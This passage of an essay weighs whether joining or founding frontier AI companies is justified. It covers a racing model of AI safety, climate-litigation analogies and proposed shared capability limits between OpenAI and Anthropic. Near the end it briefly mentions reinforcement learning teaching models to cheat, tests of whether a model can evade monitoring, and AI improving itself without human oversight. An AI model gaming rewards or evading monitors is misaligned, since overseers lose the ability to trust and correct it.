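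Carlsmith also considers the risks that colleagues could change his views and that his presence could make people trust the company too much. He and Anthropic agreed that he could write freely about AI as long as he spoke only for himself, but that the company would approve writing about his work there. He also planned to accept shares in the company. A critic objected that someone who helps to shape and judge Claude shouldn't stand to lose a fortune if the honest verdict is that it's unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real but decided to accept the shares for the time being, partly to give money away and partly for his and his family's security. He said he might change his mind.

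### Rogero's case for staying out

Joe Rogero, who wrote the Effective Altruism Forum post on whether software engineers should work at frontier AI companies, always tells them not to. He works on the communications team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. His post lists the institute among the places where readers could work instead. He has far less money at stake than an Anthropic shareholder, but he is not neutral either.

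Rogero and Carlsmith agree that no company has an adequate plan, but they disagree about what one more careful person can do inside one. Rogero thinks these companies mainly produce research that makes AI more capable, and that most of their safety work enables or excuses further progress without solving the hardest problems. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, was a breakthrough in making chatbots marketable. He also expects the pressure on employees to distort what they think, say and work on.

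Rogero then considers the usual reasons for joining. An insider could warn the public at a critical moment, but companies will probably keep the key information for senior staff, some of whom already say in private that they would speak out. A whistleblower usually gets only one chance, and what alarms an expert may not convince anyone else. An insider could also try to steer the company, but would first need to reach a position of influence, resist being changed by it, and push against the company's financial interests. Rogero thinks the most reckless company sets the pace, so persuading a careful one to slow down achieves little.

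That last point sounds much like Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause, but where Anthropic decided it had to keep up, Rogero concluded that nobody should help it do so.

Rogero's reply to the replacement claim is more original. He thinks someone who says "better me than the alternative" is assuming that they will be no better than their replacement at making AI more capable, that they will be better at making it safe, and that they couldn't do more good outside the company, for instance by working on policy. He accepts that the first assumption may be true, though he wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on it. He rejects the third as an avoidable mistake, because many policymakers are privately worried and a crisis could quickly change what is possible.

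One reader asked how companies would make AI safe without safety researchers. Rogero replied that if outsiders produced a reliable manual, a company's ordinary engineers could probably follow it. That may be too hopeful, since much safety research depends on access to unreleased models. He also argued that Anthropic couldn't delay for long even if its own researchers advised it to, because investors would leave a company that fell behind. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and it announced a six-week delay 11 days later. This counts slightly against his argument, but he could fairly answer that six weeks is not long.

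An engineer can choose between these two cases without deciding who is right about Anthropic as a whole. Carlsmith's argument covers people whose work does more to make AI safer than to speed it up. It is little help to a programmer who would work on the next model, and Carlsmith doesn't claim otherwise.

### What one more competitor does to the others

Carlsmith and Amodei both count Anthropic's contribution to the race as a downside. A new company can make its rivals hurry in ways a new employee can't, because the rivals could lose customers, investors and the chance to be first. In *Racing to the precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple mathematical model of how this competitive pressure could affect safety.

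"Racing to the Precipice" models *n* teams, each trying to build a very powerful AI first. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of caution *s* between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its caution, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI is safe with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

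Suppose first that no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself, and that all the teams choose the same level of caution. If one team then lowers its caution by a tiny amount *x*, two things change.

- Its chance of winning rises by *x*/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth *es* to it, so it gains *esx*/μ.
- It wins 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, so it loses *x*/*n*.

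Each team will keep cutting corners until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens when

*s* = μ/(*ne*),

or when *s* = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With μ at 1, the chance of disaster is as follows.

| Number of teams | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 20% | 60% | 80% |

With enmity at 0.5, two teams take every precaution. When a third team joins, each team has a smaller chance of winning, so it has less to lose from making its own AI riskier, and all three take fewer precautions. The third team is no more reckless than the others, but its entry raises the chance of disaster from zero to one third.

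Adding teams doesn't always increase the danger. If each team knows only its own skill, call it *c*, and μ is still 1, its caution is *c*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*e*). A third team makes it more likely that the winner is very skilled, and a skilled team can be careful and still win. With enmity at 0.1, adding a third team lowers the chance of disaster from 39 to 37.5 per cent, but with enmity at 1, it raises the chance from 67 to 75 per cent.

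Knowledge can also make disaster more likely. With two teams and enmity at 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if neither team knows anyone's skill and 67 per cent if each knows only its own. If every team knows everyone's skill, the leader's caution can be no greater than its lead divided by the enmity, because if it were more cautious, the second team would gain by cutting corners to overtake it.

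Armstrong and colleagues assume that only one team wins, that a disaster is equally bad for everyone, that more caution always means less speed, and that nobody can regulate the race or make a deal. They also assume that the teams differ only in skill and never learn caution from one another. Amodei would reject that last assumption, since he expects Anthropic's example to make other companies more careful. The model covers the level of danger but not when AI is built, so it can't be applied directly to acceleration.

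The paper's treatment of enmity (*e*) is still awkward for the companies. A founder who says that a rival must not get there first is expressing a high *e*. In the paper's model, the more firmly every company believes that the others would be worse, the less careful they all become, including the one that is right about its rivals.

### The same two claims in court

Governments and companies accused of worsening climate change have argued in court both that their emissions are too small to matter and that others would replace any emissions they cut. When the Dutch environmental group Urgenda sued the Netherlands for doing too little to cut greenhouse gas emissions, the government argued that the country's share of global emissions was very small, so further cuts would make little difference. Lawyers often call this the "drop in the ocean" defence.

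In December 2019 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands rejected the government's defence that Dutch cuts would make little difference to global emissions. It upheld an order to cut the country's emissions by at least 25 per cent from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The court held that every country is responsible for its own part and that no reduction is negligible, because each one leaves more of the limited amount the world can still safely emit. The judges added that accepting this defence would let any country escape responsibility by pointing to its small share or to other countries.

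The European Court of Human Rights took a similar view in April 2024, when it ruled for a group of older Swiss women who had complained about their government's climate policy. It was enough that the measures Switzerland had failed to take could have had a real prospect of reducing the harm, and the women didn't have to prove that they would have escaped it if Switzerland had acted.

In *Gloucester Resources*, an Australian case about a planned open-cut coal mine in New South Wales, the company argued that if the court refused permission, steelmakers would get the same coal from somewhere else. This argument is known as market substitution. In February 2019 Brian Preston, the chief judge of the state's Land and Environment Court, refused permission, partly because of the mine's emissions and partly because of its effects on the landscape and the local community. He found that the company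 hadn't shown that other mines would replace the coal. He also thought that an unacceptable project doesn't become acceptable because someone else might do equal damage.

Those are separate reasons. A company could answer the first with better evidence about the coal market. The second rejects premise 1, the claim that an act counts against someone only to the extent that it makes the outcome worse, so no evidence could answer it.

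Another Dutch case shows that the replacement claim can succeed. In 2021 a court in The Hague ordered the oil company Shell to cut its emissions by 45 per cent by 2030, including those from the fuel its customers burn. The court rejected Shell's argument that other companies would take its place. In November 2024 an appeal court overturned the order. It agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, but pointed out that Shell could meet a target for its customers' emissions by no longer reselling fuel that other companies produce. Those companies would then sell it through somebody else, and total emissions wouldn't fall.

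The appeal judges were thinking of a trader, who is easier to replace than a producer that leaves its own oil in the ground. AI companies differ in a similar way. A company that resells access to another company's model could disappear without slowing the field, while one that trains frontier models is more like the producer.

These rulings are only a partial guide to AI. The Dutch and Swiss cases rested on human rights law and the Australian one on planning law, and the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide is far better understood than the harm from speeding up AI by a month. But the judges consistently refused to excuse a party because its share was small. Their response to the argument that others would cause the harm anyway depended on who would step in and what they would do.

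### Limits that rivals could share

The heads of the leading AI companies can do more about their rivals than a coal company can do about the world's other mines, because each is one of the rivals that the others have in mind. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Altman said he agreed and that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

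On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how much smarter than people their systems may become. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. To pass each one, a company would have to show it had sufficient safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor what its models do. They complained that OpenAI was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed similar standards. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that every frontier company should be willing to say the same.

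A shared limit requires a common measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested one eight days earlier in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text it hasn't seen in training. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is lower when predictions are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and OpenAI's recent models score below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece rose from 37 to 40 and then to at least 45 per cent. Pachocki thinks these modest-looking improvements took the models from fluent conversation to transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity.

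He acknowledged that publishing the figures shows competitors where OpenAI stands. In the racing model, knowing where rivals stand makes everyone less careful. But without that knowledge, companies can't check whether a rival is keeping to a limit, so openness is probably worth the risk only if an agreement follows.

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's own loss figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He agreed that AI must not improve itself without human oversight, but thought that loss had serious drawbacks as a limit. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

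| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Loss measures only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards a model for doing tasks well, which is largely how o1 and o3 became much more capable than GPT-4o despite having almost the same loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the measure, and that limiting the first stage would push them to do more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat.

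He would instead combine several checks, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors working inside the companies. He also suggested that a company wait before using a new model internally to help build the next one. So the two companies disagree about what to measure, but neither now argues that a common limit is impossible.

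There are other obstacles. Amodei notes that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic also wouldn't bind xAI, Meta or anyone in China. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

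Lifland's plan requires a government to find out whether its rival would really go ahead before using that as a reason to go ahead itself. AI companies could hold themselves to the same rule. Altman had no easy way in 2015 to learn what Google would do if others held back, but in December 2026 he can ask Amodei and Kaplan, who have publicly said they want to slow down and have offered to help work out how. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep racing without seriously trying to agree to slow down, each will be partly responsible for making true the other's excuse that a rival would go ahead anyway.
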